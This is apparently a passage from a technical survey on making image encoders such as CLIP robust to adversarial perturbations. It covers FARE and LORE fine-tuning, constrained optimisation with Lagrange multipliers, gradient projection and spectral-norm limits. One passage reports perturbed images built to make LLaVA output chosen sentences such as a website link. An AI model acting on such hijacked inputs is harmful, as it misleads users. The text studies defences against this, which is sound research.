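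Within a single robust encoder, the score was somewhat informative, because images that gained more similarity also tended to gain more independent evidence, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlation was about zero. This pattern fits the fine-tuned MOCOv2 results, where features of the target animal began to appear during long attacks.

Yang and Zhou studied similarity to captions, not distances between images, so their result doesn't refute Petrov and Kwiatkowska's measures. But the result makes it risky to assume that the same amount of movement means the same thing in two encoders. Nobody has yet shown that a label-free distance score passes a comparable test.

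### From a shift to a particular classifier

A label-free shift becomes much more informative once a user has a classifier. Suppose a linear classifier gives class j the score wⱼᵀf(x), and y is the class with the highest score. Nern and colleagues prove that no change δ within the budget alters the answer if every such change satisfies

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 < \min_{j\ne y}\frac{(w_y-w_j)^\top f(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

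The right-hand side is the distance from the representation to the nearest decision boundary. If the winning class's score leads another's by 3 and their weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2, the boundary between them is 3/2 = 1.5 away. A shift of length 1 can't change which of the two classes scores higher, but a shift of length 2 might, depending on its direction.

Nern and colleagues also bound the average rise in the classifier's loss by the average worst shift, multiplied by the length of the longest weight vector and a constant. This bound is loose, at roughly 12 to 55 times the measured rise across their six combinations of encoder and task. For the CIFAR-100 encoder with a CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, the bound was 8.6 and the measured rise was 0.74. A small shift therefore limits the rise in loss for every linear classifier with modest weights, but the loss may or may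 not rise much when the shift is large.

In their experiments, every image that met the condition for an unchanged answer withstood attack, as did many that failed it. When they used the ImageNet encoder for CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, almost no image met the condition. Checking the condition with PGD is not a proof, because PGD may not find the largest shift.

The guarantee no longer holds if the user fine-tunes the encoder, because fine-tuning changes the shifts. Çağatan and colleagues found that an encoder's ranking on ImageNet predicted its robustness on other datasets well when the encoder was frozen, with a rank correlation of 0.93. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.12 for perturbations made for each image, but still 0.88 for universal ones. In image segmentation and object detection, which add large components to the encoder, the ImageNet ranking was of little use even when the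 encoder was frozen. The threat model in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that attackers can use a public encoder to make perturbations that also work against any classifier built on it, even after fine-tuning.

For a frozen encoder and a linear classifier, users can measure the shifts on their own images and compare them with the distances to the decision boundaries. The images don't need labels because the condition concerns whether the classifier's answer changes, not whether it was right. The comparison requires the raw distances in the encoder's own units, which a published quantile does not include.

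## Making CLIP robust under a constraint on what it may forget

Adversarially training a classifier can't repair a frozen CLIP encoder, so researchers fine-tune the encoder itself on attacked images. But many programs already rely on CLIP's representations, so the fine-tuned encoder must also give nearly the same output as before on ordinary images.

### FARE: holding attacked images in place

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ whose outputs share one space. To classify pictures without training examples (zero-shot classification), a user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose representation has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's.

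In 2023 Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, which trains the image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures and their class captions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two drawbacks in *Robust CLIP*. The training uses only ImageNet's captions, so it may distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so the lengths can change arbitrarily, and some programs that use CLIP depend on them.

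Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor captions. With φ₀ as the original encoder, it minimises the average of

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD approximates the maximum, and training then pulls the attacked image's representation towards the one CLIP originally gave the clean image. An attacker may leave the image unchanged, so the loss is never smaller than the squared clean shift, ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖². If the loss were zero, the encoder would match the original CLIP exactly on clean images, and attacks would not change its representations.

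Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The table gives results for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model. The shifts are squared distances from the original clean representation, measured under a 4/255 attack where stated. The accuracies are averages over 13 zero-shot datasets.

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean shift | Attacked shift | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
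|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 236.9 | 301.9 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 32.7 | 103.9 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 292.7 | 335.0 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 47.6 | 81.9 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps more clean accuracy than TeCoA at both budgets. Its robustness is similar, except in the 2/255 version under the stronger attack. Some of TeCoA's large shifts may be changes in length, which don't affect zero-shot classification.

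LLaVA passes CLIP's output to a language model to answer questions about pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder without retraining anything else. LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with the 2/255 version of FARE, and to 61.6 with the matching TeCoA encoder. They also tried to make LLaVA output chosen sentences, such as a link to a website, by altering images. With a budget of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP and none against FARE.

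### Two faults in the training

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali et al., 2025) reports that FARE training is unstable early on, especially at large budgets such as 8/255 and 10/255. Clean accuracy drops sharply near the start and doesn't fully recover.

A likely reason is that the original encoder starts with no clean shift but a very large attacked shift. The first updates therefore reduce the attacked shift, even if they also move the representations of clean images. The loss has no separate term to prevent this, so an image with an attacked shift of 80 contributes the same loss whether its clean shift is 0 or 30.

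Khodabandeh and colleagues tried adding a penalty, λ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖², with fixed weights λ from 0 to 1. Larger weights preserved clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy. Their method, LORE, replaces the penalty with a limit on the distance between φ(x) and φ₀(x).

### A separate limit for every image

LORE solves the problem

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

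for almost every input x, meaning that any exceptions have probability zero. The objective is FARE's. The constraint limits how far a clean image's representation may move, as a share of its original length. With ρ = 0.1, it may move by up to √0.1, or 32%, of that length.

One way to enforce such a limit is to project the encoder back inside it after each update. LORE instead attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ(x) to each image's constraint, which gives

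$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_\delta\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2+\lambda(x)\left(\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2-\rho\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\right)\right]$$

As in the two-channel encoder, each image's multiplier is the rate at which the optimal objective improves as that image's limit is loosened. It is zero for an image that stays strictly inside its limit at the optimum.

Storing a separate number for every possible image is impossible, so a small two-layer network computes λ(x) from the original representation φ₀(x). Its last step is the function ln(1 + eˢ), which is always positive. For each batch of images, training then proceeds as follows:

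1. PGD attacks the images once, using the current encoder.
2. The encoder takes K gradient steps to reduce the expression in square brackets, with the attacked images and the multipliers held fixed. Khodabandeh and colleagues use K = 5.
3. The multiplier network takes one step in the opposite direction, to increase the expression.

In a made-up example, an image's original representation has a squared length of 100, so its limit is 10 when ρ = 0.1. Its clean shift is 16, its attacked shift is 40 and its multiplier is 0.5, so it contributes 40 + 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 43 to the total. The encoder's gradient pulls the attacked representation towards the original with weight 1 and pulls the clean representation towards it with weight 0.5. If the attacked shift is 36 and the clean shift is 14 after five steps, the clean shift still exceeds the limit by 4.

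The multiplier step is proportional to this excess. If the image had its own adjustable s and the step size were 0.1, its multiplier would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, so the next encoder steps would put more weight on limiting the shift in the clean representation. Once the shift falls below 10, the excess is negative and the multiplier falls. In LORE, the step changes the weights of a shared network, so it also changes the multipliers for images with similar representations.

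### What duality guarantees

LORE builds on *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, in which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to minimise the average loss under attack while keeping the average clean loss at or below ρ. Their constraint applies to the average, so it needs only one multiplier, ν, although Khodabandeh and colleagues describe it as a limit on every input.

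Let P\* be the lowest loss under attack that any permitted network can achieve. The dual problem is to minimize the combined loss for each ν, then choose the ν that makes this minimum largest. The result never exceeds P\*, because the extra term is zero or negative for any network that satisfies the constraint. The two values are equal if the problem is convex and some point satisfies the constraint strictly. Neural networks make the problem non-convex, so the result may be lower than P\*.

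Robey and colleagues prove that the gap is small if the family of networks is rich enough. Suppose that for any two networks, and any weighted average of their outputs, some third network comes within α of that average. Write D̂ for the dual value computed from N training examples. Then, with high probability,

$$|P^*-\hat D|\;\le\; M\alpha+(1+\bar\nu)\max(\zeta_R,\zeta_N)$$

M limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and ν̄ is the larger of two optimal multipliers. ζ_R and ζ_N are how far the attacked and clean losses on the training examples may differ from their true averages, and both shrink as N grows. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) relies on the same kind of theorem, whose error also comes from limited expressivity and limited data.

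The theorem also shows that, at the best multiplier, some network that minimises the combined loss has a clean loss of at most ρ + ζ_N. It doesn't show that every minimiser meets the limit, or that gradient descent will find one that does. It assumes that training examples reliably predict the loss under attack, which isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

Khodabandeh and colleagues extend the argument to LORE and bound the gap by L√k·ε + η, where k is the number of values in an image, ε is the perturbation budget, L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two encoders, and η is the error in approximating mixtures of encoders. At CLIP's usual input size and a budget of 2/255, √k·ε is about 3, so the bound is loose unless L is very small. The proof also sets all the multipliers of a slightly tightened problem to zero, which is justified only if no image reaches its tightened limit.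 Without that step, the bound needs another term, η times the average multiplier.

### Why a fixed penalty can do worse

A penalty's weight stays the same whether or not the encoder is within the limit. *SAMBAR* (2026), which applies a related method to robot models that must learn new tasks without losing old ones, notes that a fixed penalty settles at a compromise, whereas a multiplier keeps rising until the constraint holds. When Robey and colleagues trained with a multiplier, the clean loss began above its limit and the multiplier rose. After several epochs, once the constraint held, the multiplier fell again, which left more weight for the loss under attack.

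Separate multipliers also allow for differences between images. Suppose that the most robust encoder would move image A's clean representation by 4 and image B's by 1. If it moves them by only a and b, the robust losses are (4 − a)² and (1 − b)². The limit on each squared shift is 1. (The example is the author's own.)

| Method | Shift of A | Shift of B | Robust loss of A | Robust loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
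| Fixed weight of 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Separate multipliers, 3 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| One multiplier of 1.92, with a limit on the average | 1.37 | 0.34 | 6.91 | 0.43 |

The fixed weight must be 3 to keep A within its limit, which restricts B unnecessarily. Separate multipliers restrict only A. A single multiplier on the average squared shift gives the lowest total loss, but A's squared shift is then 1.88, well over its limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) draws the same distinction for fine-tuning language models, where a constraint on each example creates one multiplier per example and an average constraint creates only one.

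The third row makes one of LORE's ablations harder to explain. Replacing the multiplier network with a single number left clean accuracy about the same but substantially reduced robust accuracy. Yet an average limit permits every encoder that the separate limits permit, so with the same ρ and perfect optimisation, it should give an average worst-case shift at least as small. The network's advantage must come either from how training proceeds or because accuracy depends on more than the average shift.

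The evidence that an adaptive multiplier beats a well-chosen fixed weight is also mixed. Robey and colleagues tested both with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Adaptive, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Adaptive, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
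| Fixed weight 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

They conclude that updating the multiplier is important for robustness. But the fixed weight of 0.1 beats the adaptive method with ρ = 0.5 on both measures. It was also the smallest weight they tried, and robust accuracy was still rising as the weight fell, so a smaller one might have matched the other adaptive results.

### LORE against FARE

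Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with both methods. The original encoder's accuracy, averaged over the same 13 zero-shot datasets, was 64.0% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

| Training budget | Clean, FARE | Clean, LORE | 2/255 attack, FARE | 2/255 attack, LORE | 4/255 attack, FARE | 4/255 attack, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
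| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 35.0% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 23.8% | 31.9% | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 22.2% | 30.3% | 17.1% | 22.5% |

LORE has the higher average in every column, and its lead in clean accuracy grows with the training budget. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain its robustness, because masking would tend to make the gradient-based attack weaker than Square Attack, which uses no gradients. LORE trained at 4/255 kept 40.3% accuracy under Square Attack with a budget of 2/255, and less under the gradient-based attack.

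The comparison depends heavily on how well the authors trained FARE, however. Schlarmann and colleagues had already published results for FARE on ViT-B/32 and the same datasets, and theirs are better:

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | 2/255 attack | 4/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, as trained for the LORE paper | 1/255 | 60.0% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| FARE, as trained by its inventors | 1/255 | 60.5% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
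| LORE | 1/255 | 60.5% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| FARE, as trained for the LORE paper | 4/255 | 44.7% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| FARE, as trained by its inventors | 4/255 | 48.6% | 33.7% | 21.9% |
| LORE | 4/255 | 50.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

LORE's lead at the 4/255 training budget shrinks when it is compared with the inventors' version, from 5.5 points to 1.6 on clean images and from 4.9 to 1.3 under the 2/255 attack. At the 1/255 budget, the lead almost disappears. Small differences between the two papers' tests could affect this comparison, but the clean tests at least seem to match closely, since the original CLIP scores 64.1% in one and 64.0% in the other.

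The FARE baseline may be weaker because it had fewer encoder updates. FARE originally updated the encoder after every 128 images. LORE's settings for this model list batches of at least 448 images, with five encoder steps per batch (K = 5). Both methods made the same number of passes through the data. If the FARE baseline used the same large batches but took the usual single step on each, it had a fifth as many updates as LORE and far fewer than in its original recipe. The ablation on K supports this explanation, since LORE's clean and robust accuracy improved when K rose from 1 to 3 or 5.

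On ViT-B/32 with ImageNet, LORE reached 20% robust accuracy in 68 minutes and FARE in 86. But with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional version of CLIP, LORE needed 57 minutes and FARE only 26. The multiplier network adds about 3% to the running time compared with a single multiplier.

LORE's lead varies widely across other encoders. In the next table, the CLIP encoders classify ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, classifies ImageNet.

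| Encoder | Training budget | Clean, FARE | Clean, LORE | 4/255 attack, FARE | 4/255 attack, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 58.1% | 71.5% | 19.0% | 34.7% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 4/255 | 70.6% | 73.5% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 4/255 | 69.2% | 77.3% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 8/255 | 55.1% | 75.1% | 30.0% | 36.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 4/255 | 78.3% | 80.2% | 44.0% | 49.6% |
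| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 8/255 | 69.4% | 80.5% | 44.1% | 48.5% |

On the small DINOv2 model trained at 4/255, LORE gained eight points of clean accuracy over FARE but was slightly less robust. The constraint seems most useful at large training budgets, where FARE damages the encoder most. With CLIP ViT-B/16 trained at 8/255, clean accuracy was 26.5% for FARE and 70.5% for LORE. But the constraint doesn't always prevent such a collapse. On another version of ViT-B/32, pretrained on the LAION dataset, LORE's clean accuracy at 8/255 was only 28.2%.

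### Changing ρ

Khodabandeh and colleagues also varied ρ from 0.01 to 1 with a training budget of 2/255 on ImageNet-100. In their plots, robust accuracy rose from below 10% to about 25%, while clean accuracy fell by only about two points. The average cosine similarity between the new and original representations of a clean image stayed at roughly 0.95 or higher.

If the lengths didn't change, a similarity of 0.955 would mean a squared shift of 9% of the squared length. So even when ρ = 1 allowed a shift of 100%, the typical picture probably moved only about as far as ρ = 0.1 allows. At this training budget, a limit of 0.1 may therefore matter mostly early in training, or for unusual images. (This is the author's inference from averages in a plot.)

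ρ is easier to interpret than a penalty weight because it states a permitted distance. It still needs tuning. The published runs use values from 0.01 to 0.2, depending on the model, dataset and training budget.

### The cosine guarantee is too loose

Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that if an image stays within its limit, its cosine similarity with any caption changes by at most 2√ρ. They give this as a reason LORE preserves the match between images and text. At ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.63.

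A sharper bound follows from limiting the angle by which the representation can turn. If it moves by at most √ρ of its length, it turns by at most arcsin(√ρ), which is 18.4° at ρ = 0.1. A turn of that size can change cosine similarity by at most 2 sin(9.2°), or 0.32.

Even 0.32 is far too large to protect zero-shot classification, since CLIP's similarity between a photograph and its correct short caption is itself only about 0.3. Suppose that the correct caption leads another by 0.05. Both similarities can change, so the published bound guarantees that the lead survives only if 4√ρ is below 0.05. This requires ρ to be less than 0.00016, about a six-hundredth of the value used. (These calculations are the author's own.)

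Khodabandeh and colleagues show that shifts in the representations of clean images settled below the threshold in the version trained at 4/255, yet its clean ImageNet accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 59.8% for the original CLIP. LORE preserves as much accuracy as it does because training doesn't usually move representations in the most harmful directions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

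The limit also applies only to the kind of images in the training set. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs unlike most of ImageNet, the same encoder's clean accuracy fell from 46.1% to 17.7%, and FARE's fell to 15.7%.

### Staying close to the old encoder

Later work supports the idea that limiting changes to representations protects clean accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web images with CLIP's original contrastive loss, and finds that penalising large shifts in the image representation helps preserve zero-shot ability. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared training an image tokeniser with and without labels. Training the whole system with labels gave the best clean and robust accuracy on the training task, but clean performance was severely worse when they put that tokeniser back into a larger model and tested other tasks. The tokeniser trained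 without labels transferred better.

Staying close to the original CLIP may also limit robustness. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), FARE had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. However, two versions of the paper's own method, which fine-tunes on Tiny-ImageNet, beat FARE by 15.9 and 17.5 points in average zero-shot robustness at 1/255. LORE was not among the five baselines. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by training a third encoder with FARE and TeCoA as separate experts.

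Closeness to the old encoder is an imperfect proxy for capacity, because an encoder can move far without losing capacity or stay close and still lose some. For example, if the same rotation turned every CLIP representation by 90°, the encoder would keep all the bits, all the features and the same effective dimension, and a new linear probe would work just as well. But the squared shift would be twice the squared length, which is 20 times the limit at ρ = 0.1. The rotation would break LLaVA, which depends on the old coordinates, even though the encoder would have lost no information.

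An encoder can also lose distinctions without breaking the limit. Take two pictures whose original representations have squared length 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Their squared distance is 40, so the point halfway between them is at a squared distance of 10 from each. With ρ = 0.1, the encoder may send both pictures to that point, and no later program could tell them apart. (Both examples are the author's own.)

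Tasks that depend on fine distinctions lost more accuracy in LORE's tests. With the version trained at 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.4% on STL-10's ten broad classes, but from 59.6% to 40.1% on car models and from 66.3% to 39.7% on flower species. The encoder may have merged similar pictures, but because CLIP's text encoder stayed fixed, the information might still be there in a form that the old captions no longer match. The DINOv2 tests have the same ambiguity, because Khodabandeh and colleagues kept the classification layer fixed. Training a new linear probe on each robust encoder would show how much of the lost accuracy it could recover.

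## Gradient projection: keeping an encoder inside a robustness limit

LORE adjusts its multipliers gradually, so an encoder may exceed its limits for much of training. Gradient projection tries to keep the constraints satisfied at every update. The name covers two different operations. One changes the direction of a step before taking it, so that the step runs along the edge of the permitted set. The other takes the step first and then moves the result to the nearest permitted point, as a PGD attack does when it clips pixels. (The small numerical examples below are the author's own.)

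### Finding a direction that keeps the constraints

In 1960, J. B. Rosen published a method for finding such directions under linear constraints. *The Gradient Projection Method for Nonlinear Programming. Part II. Nonlinear Constraints* (Rosen, 1961) covers nonlinear ones. Let g be the gradient of the quantity to be increased, and let each row of a matrix B be the gradient of one constraint. To a first approximation, a small step p changes the constraints by Bp. The method therefore uses the direction p closest to g for which Bp = 0.

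The part removed, g − p, must be at right angles to every permitted direction, so it is a combination of the rows of B. Write it as Bᵀμ. Multiplying g − p = Bᵀμ by B gives Bg = BBᵀμ, because Bp = 0. Solving for μ gives

$$\mu = (BB^\top)^{-1}Bg, \qquad p = \left(I - B^\top(BB^\top)^{-1}B\right)g$$

This works as long as no constraint's gradient is a linear combination of the others. The matrix in brackets leaves permitted directions unchanged and removes everything else, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, gives this as the defining property of a projection operator.

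The numbers in μ are estimates of the Lagrange multipliers. Projection and multiplier training both combine the gradient of the goal with the gradients of the constraints, using multiplier estimates as weights on the constraint gradients. Rosen's formula recalculates these weights from scratch at each step, while a multiplier method adjusts them over many steps.

For limits of the form h ≤ c, only constraints that have reached their limit belong in B. A negative entry in μ means that moving away from that limit would improve the goal, so the constraint can be dropped. Whether the method always converges was an open question for decades, until *Global convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1989) reported a complete answer.

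### A step on the two-channel encoder

In the two-channel encoder, the squared gains w₁² and w₂² may add up to at most 2. Starting from gains of (1, 1), the gradient of the information is (0.8, 0.5) in nats, and the gradient of w₁² + w₂² is (2, 2). Rosen's formula gives μ = 2.6/8 = 0.325, so

$$p = (0.8,\ 0.5) - 0.325\,(2,\ 2) = (0.15,\ -0.15)$$

The step raises the first channel's gain and lowers the second's. With a step size of 0.5, the gains become (1.075, 0.925). Their squares sum to 2.011, slightly over the limit of 2, because the step followed a straight line and the permitted gains lie on a circle. Rescaling both gains by the same factor returns them to the circle at (1.072, 0.922). The information is now 1.686 bits, up from 1.661. Another step raises it to 1.695 bits, and further steps approach the optimum of 1.700.

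Now suppose a robustness limit also caps each gain at 1. Clipping (1.072, 0.922) gives (1, 0.922), which carries only 1.605 bits, less than the starting point. The direction was correct for the allowance alone but did not account for the cap, so clipping lowered the first channel's gain without restoring the second's.

Including the caps in B avoids this mistake. At (1, 1) both gains have reached their caps, whose gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so p is zero and the encoder stays where it is. The multipliers are 0.8 and 0.5. Their sum, 1.3 nats or 1.88 bits per unit of gain, is the rate at which information is lost as the cap tightens, as given in the earlier table just below s = 1.

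The clipped encoder can also recover. At (1, 0.922), only the first gain is at its cap, so the projected gradient is (0, 0.498). A step of 0.5 would raise the second gain to 1.172, so clipping lowers it to 1.

### Projecting onto two sets in turn

Recovery isn't guaranteed if each update projects onto one set and then onto the other. Starting again from (1, 1), an unprojected gradient step of 0.5 leads to (1.4, 1.25), and the nearest point that satisfies both limits is (1, 1). But rescaling to the allowance first gives (1.055, 0.942), and then clipping gives (1, 0.942). The second gain ends up too small because the rescaling counts the part of the first gain that clipping would remove.

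Repeating this procedure doesn't fix the error. Every update ends at a permitted point, but the gains settle at about (1, 0.894), which gives 1.585 bits instead of 1.661. Clipping alone would have worked here, because any pair of gains no larger than 1 stays within the allowance.

When neither set contains the other, finding the nearest point that lies in both usually takes an iterative method. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which alternates between two simple projections but carries information from one round to the next. For convex sets, the algorithm converges to the true projection under mild conditions, but a fixed number of rounds gives only an approximation.

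### Limiting the gain of each layer

A deep encoder has many weight matrices instead of two gains, and a developer can limit the spectral norm of each one. The developer can project a matrix W onto the set of matrices with spectral norm at most s by factoring it as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values σᵢ, replacing each σᵢ with min(σᵢ, s), and multiplying the factors back together. The result is the closest permitted matrix to W in Frobenius norm.

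The uneven matrix from the comparison of image networks has one singular value of 1.9 and three of 0.36. Clipping at 1 changes only the largest value. Dividing the whole matrix by 1.9 also satisfies the limit, but it reduces the three smaller values to 0.19, weakening directions that were already within the limit. Division takes less computation, however, because it requires only the largest singular value. In a convolutional layer, either method must use the matrix of the whole convolution, since the small filter alone can have a different norm.

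Researchers have used such limits against adversarial examples for years. In 2017 Cissé and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which push weight matrices towards orthogonality after each gradient step:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta WW^\top W$$

This step changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.1, a value of 1.2 falls to 1.147 and a value of 0.8 rises to 0.829, whereas an ordinary cap would leave 0.8 unchanged. This matters for capacity because a cap lets training shrink a direction until the layer transmits almost nothing along it, while an orthogonal square matrix preserves all distances. In work that first appeared in 2018, Gouk and colleagues instead divided a layer's weights by a common factor whenever their norm exceeded a chosen limit.

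A developer can also penalise large singular values without imposing a limit. For an encoder, it makes sense to penalise only the layers that produce the representation, since users discard the later ones. In experiments from 2024, a penalty of this kind improved accuracy and robustness on classification tasks more than earlier methods that penalised every layer. The method targeted black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't compute the network's gradients, so the experiments don't show how well an encoder trained this way resists an attacker who has downloaded it.

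### Tangent steps in language-model training

The most active work on constrained weight matrices in 2026 is on training large language models. It mainly aims to keep the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking too much, so it provides tested methods but little evidence about adversarial attacks.

In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) hold the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of each hidden weight matrix W at a fixed value R. This requires the derivative of the norm. If u₁ and v₁ are the left and right singular vectors for the largest singular value, a small change Φ in W changes the norm by u₁ᵀΦv₁, so the gradient is Θ = u₁v₁ᵀ. A step Φ keeps the norm constant to first order if ⟨Θ, Φ⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, is zero.

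Xie and colleagues build their optimiser on Muon, which gives all the active singular values of an update the same size. Rosen's projection alone is not enough here, because this equalising can tilt a projected step off the permitted directions. Their optimiser therefore looks for a multiplier λ such that the equalised version of G + λΘ satisfies the constraint, where G is the gradient. The constraint function never decreases as λ increases, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the solution. First-order steps still drift away from the exact norm, as the two-channel step did, so the optimiser also rescales W to norm R at each update.

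Some versions reduce computation by accepting some error in the direction. In *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) project once, equalise once and then return the weights to the permitted set. They report much less computation per step than the method of Xie and colleagues requires, because they do not search for λ. For LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, *LoRA-TSD* (2026) alternates several times between the permitted directions and the limit on update size. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that projections onto spheres add only marginal computation.

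The gradient Θ used by Xie and colleagues exists only if a single singular value is the largest. They can reasonably ignore exact ties, which almost never happen in random matrices. But a robustness cap can create ties, because clipping sets every singular value above the cap to the cap itself. At gains of (1, 1), for example, a step that holds the first gain fixed can still raise the spectral norm by raising the second. Adapting these methods to robustness would therefore require a separate constraint for each singular value at the cap.

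### From layer limits to the whole encoder

Layer bounds multiply, so ten layers with spectral norm 1.2 allow an overall factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, assuming activation functions such as ReLU, which can't enlarge differences. To guarantee a factor of at most 2, each layer would need a norm of no more than 1.072.

The actual amplification may be far smaller than the product of the layers' norms. If one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1.2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 1.2, the product of the norms is 1.44, but the two layers together multiply both inputs by 0.6. Forcing each norm down to 1 would weaken the encoder unnecessarily, because the layers together don't amplify either input. Barsbey and colleagues included an alignment factor in their bound for this reason.

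Many networks also add a layer's input to its output. If the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so the bound for ten such blocks is 1,024. Parseval networks avoid this growth by taking a weighted average of the input and output instead of adding them.

Normalisation layers cause a different difficulty. They rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weight matrix by 5 makes almost no difference to their output. When An and colleagues raised the limit on the spectral norm fivefold in a language model with 600 million weights, perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, stayed between 15.28 and 15.31. When they removed most of the adjustable normalisation layers from a smaller model, constrained training remained stable at a learning rate where Muon failed.

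A weight matrix can meet its norm limit while the next normalisation layer restores the amplification that the limit was meant to prevent. CLIP's vision transformers contain such layers, so the product of their weight norms doesn't bound the encoder's sensitivity. A developer would have to include the normalisation layers in the bound or instead limit the shift measured under attack.

### A limit on the measured shift

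Let f be the encoder with weights θ, and let h(θ) be the average worst squared shift of its representations:

$$h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x)\|_2^2\right] \le c$$

In practice, one would divide this by the typical squared distance between the representations of different images, to remove the effect of overall scale.

This limit concerns the behaviour that matters, but no formula gives the nearest permitted encoder. The set of permitted weights has no simple shape like a ball or a box, because it depends on a maximisation for every image through a nonlinear network with millions of weights. Even checking whether an encoder belongs to the set requires searching for the worst attack on each image.

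A local approximation is still possible. Let a be the gradient of h at the current weights, and let s be the step that training would otherwise take. To first order, a step u leads to a value of h(θ) + aᵀu. If s keeps this below c, no correction is necessary. If not, aᵀu must fall by the excess, h(θ) + aᵀs − c. The shortest change that achieves this points along −a, since any movement at right angles to a adds length without affecting the total. The corrected step is therefore

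$$u = s - \frac{\max\{0,\; h(\theta)+a^\top s-c\}}{\|a\|_2^2}\,a$$

When an encoder is exactly at its limit, this removes the part of the step that would raise h, as Rosen's projection does. It also moves the weights back towards the permitted set if the encoder is already over the limit.

A single correction is inexact when the constraint is curved. For the allowance in the two-channel encoder, h is w₁² + w₂² and c is 2. Starting at (1.4, 1.25), one correction lowers h from 3.52 to 2.16, and a second lowers it to 2.003. *ENFORCE* (Lastruccio and Schweidtmann, 2025) uses the same linearise-and-project step, with several constraints at once, to make a network's outputs satisfy known equations. It proves that repeating the step works if the starting point is close enough to a solution and the constraints are well behaved there. An encoder's weights are not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

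### The gradient depends on the attack

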